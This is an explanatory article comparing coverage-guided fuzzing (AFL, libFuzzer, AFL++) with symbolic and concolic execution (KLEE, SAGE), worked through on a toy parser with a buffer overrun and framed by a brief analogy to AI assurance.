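# Coverage-guided fuzzing, symbolic execution and hybrid fuzzers, and what they suggest about assuring AI systems

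## What are fuzzing and symbolic execution?

Fuzzing and symbolic execution are automated methods for finding inputs that make a program fail. A fuzzer runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols that stand for unknown values, and records the conditions an input must meet to follow each path through the code. A program called a constraint solver then finds an input that meets those conditions or reports that none exists. A fuzzer may try a thousand inputs a second, nearly all of them useless. Symbolic execution takes far longer per input, but it derives each one from the code.

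Engineers have used both methods on the same kind of software for decades, so there is a long record of what each one finds. That record is of some interest to people who work on the safety of AI systems, because they face a similar choice. They can gain confidence in a system by testing very many cases for failures (search-heavy assurance), or by deriving what it can and cannot do from a model of it (reasoning-heavy assurance). Whether the comparison is useful depends on details of how the two methods work, and a small invented program can show most of them.

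### A parser with one bug

The program is a parser, which reads raw data and breaks it into parts. Its input is 36 bytes long.

```c
void parse(const unsigned char in[36]) {
    unsigned char buf[23];
    int n = 0;
    if (first_four_as_number(in) != TAG) return;
    if (in[4]  < 128) buf[n++] = in[4];
    if (in[5]  < 128) buf[n++] = in[5];
    /* ... one such line for each byte ... */
    if (in[35] < 128) buf[n++] = in[35];
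}
```

The parser treats the first four bytes as one 32-bit number and compares it with a fixed tag, much as an image viewer checks that a file starts with the right signature. If the tag is wrong, the parser stops. Otherwise, it goes through the other 32 bytes (the tail) and copies every byte below 128 into a 23-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory). If at least 24 of the 32 bytes are below 128, the parser writes past the end of the buffer, a bug called a buffer overrun. Attackers have broken into many computers through such bugs.

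A branch is a point where the code can go one of two ways, depending on a test. This parser has 33 branches, one for the tag and one for each byte of the tail. An edge is a jump from one straight-line block of code to the next, and the edge coverage of a run is the set of edges it takes. A path is the route a run takes from start to finish.

There are far more paths than edges. The 32 branches behind the tag have 64 outcomes, and two inputs can exercise them all. One has a tail of 16 low bytes followed by 16 high ones, and the other has the halves swapped. Neither input overruns the buffer, so a tester could cover every edge and still miss the bug. But each byte determines its branch independently of the others, so there are 2^32 paths, about 4.3 billion.

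### Random characters and stormy weather

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, describe how one of them was working from home over a dial-up line on a stormy night. Rain put stray characters on the line, which was expected, but it was surprising that they crashed basic Unix programs. According to Barton Miller's page at the University of Wisconsin, Miller put the problem on a list of projects for a graduate operating systems class in the autumn of 1988.

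The team's program, fuzz, only generated random characters. They fed streams of up to 100,000 characters to 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix. On every version they tested at length, between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung. The two most popular text editors were among the programs that failed. Code that went past the end of an array was one of the most common causes.

Douglas McIlroy, one of the early Unix developers, recalled a forerunner of fuzzing in a mailing-list exchange with McVoy (2022). Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main Unix directory. Many crashed, and nobody felt moved to fix them.

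A fuzzer also needs an oracle, the test for whether a run counts as a failure. Miller and colleagues used a very crude one. They counted crashes and hangs as failures but did not check whether any program's output was correct. A program crashes when the operating system stops it for doing something illegal, such as accessing memory it doesn't own. Unix leaves a file behind after a crash, and a script looked for that file.

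Crashes are a convenient oracle because they need no knowledge of what the program is for, but many bugs don't cause one. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) points out that an overrun can replace one valid memory address with another. The program then runs to completion with a wrong result, and the fuzzer doesn't detect the error. The parser's overrun could also go undetected, because the 24th low byte lands just one place past the buffer and may overwrite something that doesn't matter.

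The usual remedy is a sanitizer, a compiler add-on that turns silent memory errors into crashes. The best known, AddressSanitizer, adds checks to memory accesses and aborts the program when an access is out of bounds. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, this typically slows the program by a factor of two, so a tester gets about half as many runs in the same time but sees failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. From here on, we assume that the parser's developers have switched it on and that every overrun ends in a crash.

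### Symbols instead of numbers

Symbolic execution is the older of the two techniques. The standard reference is King's *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (1976), though King had already proposed the idea in *A New Approach to Program Testing* (1975). Boyer, Elspas and Levitt's *SELECT* (1975) was a similar system.

Testing leaves any untested input in doubt, while proof covers all inputs but needs a precise specification and a lot of careful work. As a compromise, King proposed running the program on symbols instead of specific values. For example, a procedure that adds three numbers returns 9 for the inputs 1, 3 and 5. Given the symbols α₁, α₂ and α₃, it returns α₁ + α₂ + α₃, so a single run covers every case (leaving aside numbers too large for the machine).

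Branches make this harder, because a symbolic value may not determine which branch to take. King handled this by keeping a formula, now usually called the path constraint, which is the conjunction of the conditions an input must meet to follow a given path. The formula starts as "true". At each branch, the engine checks whether the formula already determines which branch to take. If it does, execution continues along that branch. If both are possible, execution forks into two copies, one of which adds the branch's condition to its formula while the other adds the negation. The result is a tree with one leaf for each path that some real input can follow.

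King also noticed that if a program's tree is finite and someone has written down its correct behaviour as a formula, exploring the whole tree and proving the program correct are the same process. Fuzzing can't provide such a proof. Miller and colleagues conceded that they couldn't estimate how many bugs remained in the programs they had tested, and they offered their method as a complement to existing test procedures. If the parser's developers enlarged the buffer to 32 bytes, a complete symbolic execution would prove that the overrun was gone, while a billion fuzzing runs that found nothing would only make it unlikely that a common failure remained.

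In the 1970s, it was hard to decide whether the formulas could be satisfied. King's system, EFFIGY, handled only integers and simple arrays of integers, and at an undecided branch it stopped and let the programmer choose a direction. According to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025), the method became practical when good SMT solvers arrived. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and these solvers handle formulas about machine integers and arrays as well as true-or-false variables. In one of the paper's examples, a program doubles its input x and takes a different branch if the result is 12. The engine sends the solver the formula x · 2 = 12 and gets back x = 6.

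### Black, grey and white boxes

Testers classify these tools by how much of the program they examine. A blackbox tool, such as Miller's fuzz, uses only the program's inputs and outputs, while a whitebox tool analyses the code itself. Manès and colleagues trace the term "white-box fuzzing" to 2007, when Patrice Godefroid used it for a form of symbolic execution that follows the path taken by one concrete input and collects the conditions along it. Microsoft's *A brief introduction to fuzzing and why it’s an important tool* explains that the tool then negates these conditions one at a time and solves for new inputs that take different paths. This technique is also called concolic execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic".

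Greybox tools fall between blackbox and whitebox tools. They collect some information that takes little computation to gather from each run, usually coverage, without analyzing the code's full meaning. Coverage-guided fuzzing, the main greybox method, keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and mutates them further. AFL and libFuzzer are well-known examples. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025), a paper on testing JavaScript engines, still uses this classification and lists libFuzzer and AFL's successor AFL++ as greybox. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are blurry, since some blackbox tools collect a little information and whitebox tools often use approximations.

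Most fuzzers start from a seed, an input that the fuzzer mutates to make new inputs, for example by flipping bits or deleting a block of bytes. A valid file makes a good seed because most of its mutants are still nearly valid, so they get past the early checks that would reject random noise. The *Efficient Fuzzer Guide*, written for developers of Chromium, the browser code behind Chrome, reports that good seeds can often raise coverage by an order of magnitude.

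### What each method costs on the parser

A fuzzer with no seed for the parser could generate all 36 bytes at random. It is fair to assume 1,000 runs a second, since Chromium asks developers to reach at least that speed.

The first four bytes match the tag with probability 2^-32, so the fuzzer needs 2^32 runs on average to get past it. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days. Coverage feedback doesn't shorten the wait if the program compares all four bytes at once, because an input with three bytes right takes the same edges as an input with none right. A seed with the correct tag would remove the problem, but that requires already having a file that passes the check.

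A constraint solver gets past the tag check with one query. The path constraint requires the first four bytes, read as a number, to equal TAG, and the code contains the value of TAG.

Behind the tag things look very different. A random byte is below 128 half the time, so the chance that at least 24 of the 32 are low is the chance of at least 24 heads in 32 tosses of a coin:

(C(32,24) + C(32,25) + … + C(32,32)) / 2^32 = 15,033,173 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1/286

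Here C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bytes are low. About one random tail in 286 triggers the overrun, so a fuzzer that already has the tag finds one in about a third of a second. Without the tag, it must generate both the tag and such a tail in the same run, which takes 286 times 50 days on average, or roughly 39 years. Nearly all of those runs fail at the first comparison.

Symbolic execution handles the tail poorly because every byte forks the execution again, leaving 2^32 paths to enumerate. This is called path explosion, where the number of paths grows, often exponentially, with the number of branches. Bailey and Nicholas give nearly the same code, a separate test on each input byte, as a standard way to cause it, and add that the pattern is common in file parsers and device drivers. In *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018)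 judge that exhaustive exploration is unlikely to scale beyond small applications for this sort of reason.

The 2^32 figure measures the work of exploring every path, as a proof would require. Finding one crash can take much less work, because one path in 286 leads to it. An engine that always tried the low side first would hit the overrun on its first path, while one that always tried the high side first, and backtracked from the last byte, would go through 16,777,215 harmless paths before reaching a bad one. Some engines can also avoid part of the enumeration by merging similar paths. But even an engine that finds the crash early has to interpret the code step by step and call a solver repeatedly to choose bytes, when choosing them at random would have worked well enough.

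So each method does well on the part of the parser where the other does badly. If a solver supplies the tag and random bytes fill the tail, the 39 years shrink to one query and a few hundred runs.

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the tool of that name, makes the same point with toy programs. One compares its input with a single 32-bit constant. Another counts how many of 100 characters are the letter B and fails if the answer is exactly 25, which creates 2^100 states for a symbolic execution engine. The paper calls the first kind of input "specific", since very few values will do, and the second kind "general". However, the counting program is harder for a fuzzer than the parser's tail. Uniformly random bytes would contain exactly 25 Bs about once in 10^37 tries, so blind guessing is hopeless there too, and a fuzzer can succeed only if it keeps the inputs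 that bring the count closer to 25.

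## How does a coverage-guided fuzzer make progress with blind mutations?

A coverage-guided fuzzer mutates its inputs without any model of what the bytes mean, but it keeps the rare mutants that reach new code and mutates them further. Over many small steps, it can produce an input that it would almost never hit on in a single guess, provided that each step changes the coverage.

The best-known fuzzer of this kind is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop). Its author described the main loop in a mailing-list post, Zalewski's *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* (2014). Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

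1. Take the next seed from a queue of files.
2. Trim it, by cutting out blocks of bytes that make no difference to the coverage.
3. Make many mutants of it and run the program on each.
4. Compare each run's coverage with everything seen so far. If the mutant did something new, add it to the end of the queue. Otherwise throw it away.
5. At the end of the queue, go back to the first file.

The fuzzer saves inputs that crash the program in a separate folder. It adds new seeds to the queue without removing old ones, so the queue can hold files that use incompatible features of the same format. AFL discards nearly all the mutants it makes. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) reports that AFL often makes about 80,000 mutants of a seed, which takes around a minute, before it moves on to the next.

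### How AFL records a run

AFL needs to know which edges a run took, and it needs to find out cheaply. When a developer compiles a program for AFL, the compiler inserts a little extra code at each branch point. With the variables renamed, it amounts to these three lines, according to AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* (AFL++ is AFL's successor, and the project still hosts the original design document):

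```c
here = BLOCK_ID;
map[here ^ previous]++;
previous = here >> 1;
```

`BLOCK_ID` is a random number that the compiler picks for each block of code. `map` is a 64 kB array of one-byte counters, which the program fills in and the fuzzer reads. The symbol `^` means XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The second line XORs the current block's number with the previous block's, uses the result as a position in `map`, and adds one to the counter there, which stands for the edge between the two blocks.

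The third line shifts the stored number one bit to the right, which halves it. Without the shift, a jump from A to B would use the same counter as a jump from B to A, because XOR gives the same answer in either order. Every block that jumps straight back to itself would use counter 0, since any number XORed with itself is zero. For example, if A is 12 and B is 10, A→B and B→A would both use counter 6 without the shift. With the shift, A→B uses counter 12, B→A uses 9, A→A uses 10 and B→B uses 15. The code in Zalewski's 2014 post still lacked the shift.

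Two unrelated edges can still share a counter by chance, and the fuzzer may then mistake a new edge for an old one. The whitepaper puts the share of colliding edges at 0.75% for a program with 1,000 branches, 7% for 10,000 and 30% for 50,000. This is what we'd expect if edges were assigned at random to 65,536 slots. With 1,000 edges, an average of about 500 slots are already taken when each edge is added, and 500/65,536 is 0.76%. A larger map would have fewer collisions, but AFL has to scan the map after every run, and 64 kB is small enough to scan in microseconds.

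### What counts as new

AFL keeps a mutant if it takes an edge that no earlier run took, or if it takes a known edge a noticeably different number of times. It sorts the counts into eight buckets (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more) and ignores changes within a bucket. A block that runs twice instead of once therefore counts as new, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 doesn't.

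The whitepaper illustrates the first rule with three runs:

- Run 1: A → B → C → D → E
- Run 2: A → B → C → A → E
- Run 3: A → B → C → A → B → C → A → B → C → D → E

Run 2 is new because it contains the edges C→A and A→E, which had not appeared before. Run 3 follows a different path from the other two, but all its edges have already appeared, so the first rule rejects it. The bucket rule would accept it because A→B now happens three times. But among runs that go round the same loop 40, 41 or 42 times, AFL keeps only the first, because those counts fall in the same bucket.

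AFL avoids path explosion because every seed it adds must fill at least one new combination of edge and bucket, and each edge has only eight buckets, however many paths run through it. For most programs the queue ends up with 1,000 to 10,000 entries.

The parser from the previous section is an extreme case. The first input with the right tag takes one of the two outcomes at each of the 32 tail branches. AFL keeps a later input with that tag only if it takes at least one of the 32 remaining outcomes for the first time. So AFL keeps at most 33 inputs with the right tag, although 2^32 paths follow the tag check.

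The drawback is that AFL does not track combinations of branch outcomes. Once it has seen both outcomes of every tail branch, it does not favor an input with 23 low bytes over one with 5, although the first is one byte away from the overrun. Hit counts would help a little if the parser handled the tail in a loop, because the loop would copy one byte for each low byte. AFL would treat an increase from 15 copies to 16 as new, but not an increase from 20 to 21. This hardly matters for the parser, since one random tail in 286 triggers the bug, but it would matter a lot for a bug that needed a rarer combination.

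### Four small steps or one big one

Now suppose the parser instead checks the tag one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The fuzzer starts from a seed of 36 arbitrary bytes, and none of the first four is correct. Each mutation overwrites one randomly chosen byte with a random value.

A mutation hits the first byte with probability 1/36 and gives it the right value with probability 1/256, so the fuzzer needs 36 × 256 = 9,216 mutants on average to get that byte right. The lucky mutant then reaches the second comparison. No earlier run took that edge, so the fuzzer keeps the mutant as a seed. It needs another 9,216 mutants of the new seed, on average, to get the second byte right. The whole tag takes

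4 × 36 × 256 = 36,864

mutants, or about 37 seconds at 1,000 runs a second. (This assumes that the fuzzer always works on its newest seed. AFL also spends time on older ones, so it would take somewhat longer.)

The actual parser compares all four bytes at once, so a partial match doesn't show up in the coverage. AFL throws away a mutant with three correct bytes, so all four have to be correct in the same mutant.

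Mutating a seed is worse than guessing from scratch here. If each mutant changes four randomly chosen bytes, it has about one chance in 59,000 of picking the four bytes of the tag, and then one chance in 4.3 billion of giving them the right values. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 8,000 years on average, compared with 50 days for completely random inputs. This is why people who work on fuzzers care so much about hard branches, which random mutation is very unlikely to pass. Some newer fuzzers split wide comparisons into single bytes, which turns the second kind of check back into the first, or log the values that the program compares.

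Real file formats have both kinds of check. Böhme and colleagues mention that AFL has produced valid JPEG images from an almost empty seed. But when a user on the mailing list wanted to start AFL without any input files, Zalewski replied that it was "pretty unlikely" to produce a PNG that way. PNG files begin with an eight-byte signature, and every chunk of data has a 32-bit checksum.

### Making the runs count

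Much of the rest of AFL is designed to use computer time more efficiently. The whitepaper describes the tool as a collection of hacks that worked in practice, and most of them are simple.

**Favoured seeds.** Many seeds in the queue cover the same edges, so AFL favours a smaller set that still covers them all. It scores seeds by running time and file size and records the best-scoring seed for each edge. It then goes through the edges in order, and if no favoured seed covers an edge yet, it adds that edge's best seed to the set. This set is usually five to ten times smaller than the queue. While any favoured seed is still unfuzzed, AFL skips 99% of the others. Otherwise, it skips 95% of the others that it has already fuzzed and 75% of those it hasn't.

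AFL trims each seed by deleting blocks and keeping each deletion that leaves the coverage map exactly the same. This typically makes a file 5–20% smaller. Programs process short files faster, and a random change to a short file is more likely to hit something important.

AFL mutates each seed file in two stages. The first is deterministic and works through the file in order, flipping bits, adding and subtracting small integers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest integer. Each mutant differs from its seed in only one place, so a crash at this stage is fairly easy to explain. The second stage is random. It combines several changes in one mutant and sometimes splices two seeds together. If AFL finds during the first stage that changing some part of the file never affects the path, it can skip that part in the remaining deterministic steps. This saves 10–40%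 of the runs for wordy text formats, and up to 90% for tar archives, which contain a lot of padding.

AFL times out any run that takes more than about five times as long as usual, even if it was reaching new code. The rationale is that a mutant that adds 1% to the coverage but runs 100 times slower isn't worth keeping, because the fuzzer will probably find a faster way to reach the same code. The whitepaper reports that, in tests, longer limits weren't worth the extra time.

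**The fork server.** To start a program, the operating system has to load it, link it to its libraries and initialise them. For a small parser, this can take longer than reading the input. With a fork server, an idea that Zalewski credits to Jann Horn, the program does all this once and then stops. For each new input, the operating system copies the stopped program, and the copy shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. This usually makes fast programs run 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Developers who are willing to edit their program can also move the stopping point past slow set-up code, which speeds up some programs by a factor of ten or more. They can also have one process handle many inputs in a loop ("persistent mode"), which can give a speedup of five times or more.

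None of this identifies which seeds are promising, and Böhme and colleagues argue that AFL wastes a lot of effort as a result. They give the example of a program that reads images. Perhaps 90% of the mutants of a valid image follow the path that rejects invalid files, compared with perhaps 99.999% of the mutants of an invalid image. Over time the queue fills up with invalid images, and AFL keeps generating tens of thousands of mutants from each one.

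AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, generates only a few mutants from a seed at first, then exponentially more each time it selects that seed again. It also generates fewer mutants from seeds whose paths many mutants have already followed. In 24-hour runs on GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling program files, it found three vulnerabilities that AFL missed and found six others about seven times faster. AFLFast used the same mutations as AFL, so the gain came entirely from choosing which seeds to mutate and for how long.

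### How much does the feedback help?

The whitepaper describes an experiment on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes (a "diff") to a text file. The fuzzer started from a dummy text file, not a diff, so it had to find the diff format on its own. The longer of the two runs without feedback had about as many executions as the runs with feedback.

| What guided the fuzzer | Edges reached | Most advanced input it produced |
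|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting file alone) | 163 | none |
| Nothing, one round of mutation | 205 | first 2 bytes of an RCS diff |
| Nothing, long run | 265 | first 4 bytes of a context diff |
| Block coverage | 1,130 | almost valid RCS diff |
| Edge coverage | 2,070 | context diff with one chunk |
| Edge coverage and hit counts (AFL) | 2,597 | context diff with four chunks |

The long blind run found 102 edges beyond those of the starting file, while AFL found 2,434. Tracking edges rather than blocks also makes a large difference. A run that visits familiar blocks in a new order covers new edges but adds nothing to block coverage. The whitepaper argues that security bugs have more to do with unexpected transitions than with reaching a new block.

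In a second experiment, the fuzzer started from a valid diff and used only the simple deterministic mutations. The starting file alone reached 717 edges, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 and AFL reached 2,040. AFL therefore found about twice as many new edges as blind fuzzing, compared with 24 times as many in the first experiment. It also found the only crash. Feedback seems to help most when the seed is poor, though the two experiments also used different mutations. Both experiments tested the same program, and the whitepaper doesn't report repeated trials, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratios, but the methods ranked in the same order both times.

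### libFuzzer

libFuzzer belongs to the LLVM compiler project and uses the same kind of loop, but it runs everything inside a single process. A developer writes a harness, a small function that accepts an array of bytes and passes it to the code under test. For the parser it could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size == 36) parse(data);
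    return 0;
}
```

libFuzzer calls this function over and over with new inputs. There is no program to start each time, so it can be much faster than AFL without persistent mode. It is also more restrictive and more fragile, as LLVM's documentation concedes. If one input changes a global variable, the next run starts from the changed value. If the code under test exits, the fuzzer exits with it. The harness also determines what libFuzzer can find. This one never tries a file of the wrong length, so it would miss any bug in how the larger program handles short files.

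libFuzzer uses the word "features" for the signals that it looks at when judging whether an input is new. They include edges and bucketed hit counts. With an option called value profile, they also include how closely the two sides of a comparison match, so that three correct bytes of a tag can count for more than none. But more kinds of novelty also mean more seeds to work through. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, in *AFL++* (2020), note that on some programs libFuzzer does worse with value profile than without it.

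libFuzzer's original developers have moved on to another fuzzer, Centipede. LLVM still fixes important bugs in libFuzzer but tells users not to expect major new features.

### AFL++ and LibAFL

AFL has been dormant for years. According to its *ChangeLog*, version 2.53b of July 2019 made no functional changes. By then, outside developers had written many patches and researchers had published many modified versions. AFL++ began as a collection of these.

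Some of AFL++'s changes fix weaknesses in AFL's design. AFL's one-byte counters go back to zero after 255, so an edge that a run takes exactly 256 times looks as if the run never took it. AFL++ makes the counter skip zero. Fioraldi and colleagues also tried a counter that stops at 255, but found that it made the fuzzer worse. AFL++'s *Changelog* reports that the default coverage map has had no collisions since version 2.66c. But about 5% of edges still went unrecorded until version 4.33c, according to the release notes reprinted in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of aflplusplus*.

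Other changes reversed earlier design decisions. Version 3.00c replaced the walk through the queue with a weighted random choice of seeds and switched the deterministic stage off by default. Version 4.20c switched a redesigned deterministic stage back on. Version 4.31c switched splicing off because research had shown it was counterproductive. In persistent mode, AFL++ also passes inputs to the program through shared memory, which Fioraldi and colleagues found could make fuzzing 10 to 20 times as fast as making a fresh copy of the program for every input.

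It is hard to predict which of these techniques will help. When Fioraldi and colleagues compared six configurations, every technique did well on some programs and badly on others. They then picked settings by hand for 13 of the 21 programs in a Google benchmark, which raised the average coverage score by 7%.

LibAFL, from the same group of developers, is a library of fuzzer parts written in Rust. Users can replace any part, for instance to mutate syntax trees instead of raw bytes. LibAFL can also be used in place of libFuzzer. Trail of Bits' *Extending Ruzzy with LibAFL* (2026) describes how the security firm connected LibAFL to Ruzzy, its fuzzer for Ruby code, partly because libFuzzer was in maintenance mode. Existing harnesses kept working once the developers had solved some linking and start-up problems.

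AFL++ is still in active use. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran version 5.01a on ten Linux utilities, each in a human-written and an AI-written version. They also ran an updated copy of the original random fuzzer, which Miller's team used to crash Unix utilities in the 1980s. AFL++ found 10 crashes and the old fuzzer found 7, with none in common. Three of those 7 were in the text viewer *less*, for which the study reports no AFL++ results, so AFL++ led 10 to 4 on the programs that both tools tested. The old fuzzer varied the command-line options and the input data together, while AFL++ varied only one at a time, which may explain some of what AFL++ missed.

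Coverage-guided fuzzers may no longer be getting much better at reaching new code. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 CPU-hours to measure AFL++'s progress over the years. A few techniques brought isolated gains, but overall progress in coverage had largely stalled, as it had for LibAFL and for Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines.

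One possible cause is the fuzzer's central rule of keeping only inputs that add new coverage. Under this rule, it discards an input that reaches familiar code by a different route, even if that input would have made a better seed than the one in the queue. Schiller (2026), in *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing*, studies a side effect of this rule called "input shadowing". He proposes restarting the fuzzer from time to time and clearing what it has recorded, which improved both exploration and bug discovery in his experiments.

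## How does symbolic execution work, and where does its time go?

Symbolic execution engines come in two main designs. One explores many paths side by side, splitting a path in two at each branch that could go either way. The other follows one ordinary run, then works out which changes to the input would have made it take a different path.

### Forking at each branch

EXE (2006) and its successor KLEE use the first design. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) describe KLEE as a cross between an operating system and an interpreter. It keeps a pool of states, each of which is a paused copy of the program with its own memory, position in the code and path constraint. KLEE picks a state, runs it for a short time slice and picks again. A memory location can hold an ordinary number or an expression such as `in[4] + 1`.

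At an undecided branch, KLEE forks as King proposed. It clones the state and sends one copy down each path. On the parser from the first section, it forks once at the tag check and then at each of the 32 tail bytes in the copy with the right tag.

KLEE also adds branches that the programmer never wrote. Before a division, it checks whether the divisor could be zero, and before a memory access, it checks whether the address could be out of bounds. If an error is possible, KLEE solves for an input that triggers it and saves that input as a test case. It then continues along the path where the error doesn't happen. In `tr`, a small Minix program that replaces characters in text, KLEE found that the arguments `[ "" ""` make the program read past the end of a string. KLEE took two minutes to generate 37 tests that together covered every executable statement of `tr`.

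The pool of states grows quickly. With memory capped at 1 GB, KLEE peaked at 95,982 simultaneous states on `hostid`, a utility that just prints a number identifying the machine. The average peak across the GNU Coreutils (the standard Unix command-line tools) was 51,385. EXE used a separate operating system process for each state, whereas KLEE's states share any memory they haven't changed. Even so, if KLEE advanced all its states on the parser together, it would have 131,072 states after 17 tail bytes, with 15 bytes left.

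Since KLEE can't finish most programs, the order in which it runs states matters a lot. KLEE alternates between two heuristics. One walks down the tree of forks and chooses a random direction at each, so a loop that produces thousands of states doesn't dominate the search. The other gives priority to states that look likely to reach uncovered code soon.

### Following one run

DART, which Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen published in 2005, uses the second design, concolic execution. So does SAGE, a Microsoft tool for testing Windows programs that read files. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) explains that SAGE first runs the program on a seed and records every machine instruction. SAGE then replays the recording with symbols in place of the input bytes, and notes a condition at each branch that depends on the input.

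On the parser, this would go as follows. Suppose that TAG is 1,145,258,561, that the parser treats the first byte as the least significant one, and that the seed consists of 36 bytes with the value 200. Call the bytes b0 to b35. The tag check fails and the run stops, so the path constraint has a single condition:

b0 + 256·b1 + 65,536·b2 + 16,777,216·b3 ≠ 1,145,258,561

To get past the check, the engine negates the condition:

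b0 + 256·b1 + 65,536·b2 + 16,777,216·b3 = 1,145,258,561

Each byte lies between 0 and 255, so the only solution is 65, 66, 67, 68. The engine writes these four values into the seed and leaves the other 32 bytes unchanged.

The second run passes the tag check. All its tail bytes are still 200, so the parser copies nothing, and the path constraint now has 33 conditions:

(the tag equation) ∧ b4 ≥ 128 ∧ b5 ≥ 128 ∧ … ∧ b35 ≥ 128

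To leave this path at a particular branch, the engine keeps the conditions before that branch, negates the branch's own condition and drops everything after it. For the third tail byte, this gives

(the tag equation) ∧ b4 ≥ 128 ∧ b5 ≥ 128 ∧ b6 < 128

and the solver might return b6 = 0.

A depth-first search negates only the last condition, so each symbolic execution produces at most one new input. SAGE uses a generational search, which tries negating each condition in turn and produces 32 new inputs from this run. SAGE records the branch where each new input left its parent's path and changes only later branches when it expands that input, so the search doesn't generate the same path twice. It runs all the new inputs, scores each by how many blocks of code it reaches for the first time, and then expands the one with the highest score.

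This makes a big difference when symbolic execution is slow. In one search on a media parser, a single symbolic execution took 25.5 minutes on average, while an ordinary test took seconds. A depth-first search spent over ten hours on 18 tests and found no crashes. From the same seed, the generational search produced 1,253 tests in about ten hours from six symbolic executions, and 15 of those tests crashed the program. It also reached 9,564 new blocks, compared with 244 for depth-first search. Godefroid and colleagues studied only two applications in this detail and urge caution about their general observations.

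The score is less useful on the parser. As with AFL's coverage feedback, once the search has covered both outcomes of every tail branch, all further inputs score the same, however close they are to the overrun. SAGE would reach the overrun in a few dozen more symbolic executions if it happened to pick the right inputs among those tied, but if it finished each generation before starting the next, it would run more than four billion harmless inputs first.

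The seed matters too. If the seed had been 36 zeros, the second run would already have crashed, because the engine would have kept 32 low bytes in the tail. In Godefroid and colleagues' tests on real programs, no single seed file led SAGE to all the crashes in either media parser.

### Too many paths

An engine can avoid some path explosion by summarising a piece of code in a formula instead of walking through it again and again. Christakis and Godefroid (2015), in *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser*, illustrate this with a program that calls a small function on each of 100 numbers. The function returns 1 if its argument x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the program fails if exactly three of the numbers are positive. There are 2^100 paths, but one formula summarises the function:

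(x > 0 ∧ result = 1) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ result = 0)

The engine can put 100 copies of this formula into one query and require their results to add up to three. At most four tests then cover all the paths.

The same trick works on the parser. For each tail byte, let r be 1 if the byte is low and 0 if it isn't. The overrun happens when

r4 + r5 + … + r35 ≥ 24

where each r has a two-part formula like the one above. A solver can satisfy this at once by making every tail byte zero. If the developers enlarged the buffer to 32 bytes, the 24 would become 33. No 32 ones and zeros add up to 33, so the solver would report that there is no solution, and this one answer would prove that the overrun was gone.

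But the formula now contains all the alternatives the engine would otherwise have explored one at a time, so it takes more work to solve. Christakis and Godefroid consider it an open question when this trade is worthwhile.

Loops also cause trouble, because each pass can add a condition. Suppose a loop counts down to zero from an input byte t, which is 200. The recording contains 200 conditions, but two of them, t − 199 > 0 and t − 200 ≤ 0, imply all the rest. SAGE discards the redundant ones. In one search on a media parser, this cut the number of conditions tenfold, and without it SAGE ran out of memory.

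### Solver time

Cadar and colleagues found that solving took up 92% of KLEE's running time when they switched off its two main shortcuts. With both on, that share fell to 41%, the average number of queries dropped from 13,717 to 699, and the running time fell from 300 seconds to 20.

The first shortcut is to leave out irrelevant conditions. If an engine wants to change b20 in the parser, it doesn't need to send the solver the conditions on the other 35 bytes, because none of them involves b20. The second is a cache of old answers, which can settle new queries that are similar but not identical. If a set of conditions has no solution, adding more conditions won't create one. If a set has a solution, the same solution still works after some conditions are removed. If the engine adds a condition, the old solution often happens to satisfy it, which is quick to check. The cache works much better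 on queries that the first shortcut has already cut down.

Some queries remain hard whatever the engine does. The general problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any such algorithm must be, but this hasn't changed practical solvers. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) calculates that the new algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical solvers for true-or-false formulas use.

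In practice, the kind of arithmetic matters more than the worst case. Bailey and Nicholas say non-linear and floating-point arithmetic are particularly difficult. Compression and cryptography are also hard because they mix many input bytes into each output. For example, the Unix program `file`, which identifies file types, tries to decompress its input at one point. *QSYM* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that a concolic engine gets stuck there computing the constraints and never reaches the interesting code that follows.

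An engine can simplify such conditions by replacing part of an expression with the value it had in the recorded run. SAGE did this for multiplication, division and bitwise operations. The new input may then not follow the path the engine predicted, which Godefroid and colleagues call a divergence. In the runs where they measured divergences, the rate was often over 60%, partly because SAGE also ignored some instructions and didn't analyze pointers that depend on the input. SAGE still found bugs because it actually runs every input, and a diverging input goes to the back of the queue if it reaches nothing new.

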